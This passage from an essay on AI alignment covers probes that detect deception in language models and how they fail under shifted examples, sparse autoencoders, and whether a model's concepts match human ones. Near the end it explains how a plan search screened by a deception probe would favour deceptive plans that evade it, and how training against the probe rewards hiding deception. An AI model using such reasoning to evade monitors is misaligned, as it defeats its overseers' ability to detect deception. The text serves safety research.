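Probes can work well under such conditions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a probe for deception in a language model with 70 billion parameters. Given one deceptive and one honest answer from a role-playing test, the probe would score the deceptive one higher 96% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary responses, it caught 87% of the deceptive ones.

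A probe's accuracy can fall sharply when the examples change. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations which abilities a request calls for, on three separate scales. For one model, the probes got all three right on 94% of ordinary requests, but on only 60% of requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Classifiers given only the text scored between 36 and 39% on those misleading requests, so the activations contained information beyond the wording, but the probes had partly relied on the wording too. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) found that changing the language of a question often reduced accuracy and shifted the internal representation of the fact, so a probe fitted in one language may not work in another.

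A probe may also detect something other than what its designers intended. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes used a model's activations to predict whether it would fail to answer a question, and scored 0.58 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based on how often five other models had failed the same question scored 0.86 to 0.93. The probes may therefore have detected that a question was hard for models in general, rather than what this model knew.

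Asking the model takes less work than probing it, but the answers can differ from what a probe finds. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether models recognise analogies. For rhetorical analogies, probes found information in open models that the models failed to use when asked. For analogies between stories, probing and asking did about equally badly.

Sparse autoencoders, which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, don't need labels. They break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then name each feature after looking at what activates it. This can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the name still reflects what a person sees in the examples. A feature that is active whenever people would say "diamond" could stand for the diamond or for people's belief that it is there, and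 only examples in which people are wrong could distinguish the two. Researchers can create such examples by hiding facts from the labellers, at least for deceptions that the researchers can think of.

### Is it enough that the model holds the concept?

On an optimistic view, most of the work of attaching values is already done once the model has learned its concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. If a large model has a similar list, designers only have to pick out the right item. Choosing one concept from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no distinctions. Language models learned from text in which people often discuss what they value, so their lists probably include most human concepts in some form.

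The argument is strong for concepts that ordinary examples can distinguish. But a good model of people contains both "the diamond is safe" and "a person would think the diamond is safe", and no number of labels from people who have seen the same video will distinguish the two.

It's also hard to tell whether the model's concept is the same as ours. An exam question can test a student because students misunderstand a subject in familiar ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same question is a valid test for a language model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. Otherwise the model can pass with a concept that no person would hold.

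A system can represent a human concept perfectly and still not pursue it, so designers also have to make the right variable control what the system does. A chess program can represent its opponent's plan in detail and use that knowledge only to defeat the plan. In the vault example, the predictor represents the theft accurately, but the search still chooses the plan that allows the theft because it depends only on the predicted human judgement.

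Optimists can reply that training already does this to a useful degree. When someone asks a language-model assistant for a polite letter, it usually applies roughly the concept of politeness they intended, although nobody defined that concept or located it in the network. This is good evidence about everyday requests, where people can see the result and correct it.

It is weaker evidence about a system that searches hard for the highest score. Suppose a designer used the deception probe to screen plans, and it worked as well as it did in the test. About 130 of every 1,000 deceptive plans would get through. If deceptive plans also scored higher than honest ones, the search would tend to choose from those 130. Training the system against the probe could make matters worse, because it would reward hiding deception from the probe as well as removing it.
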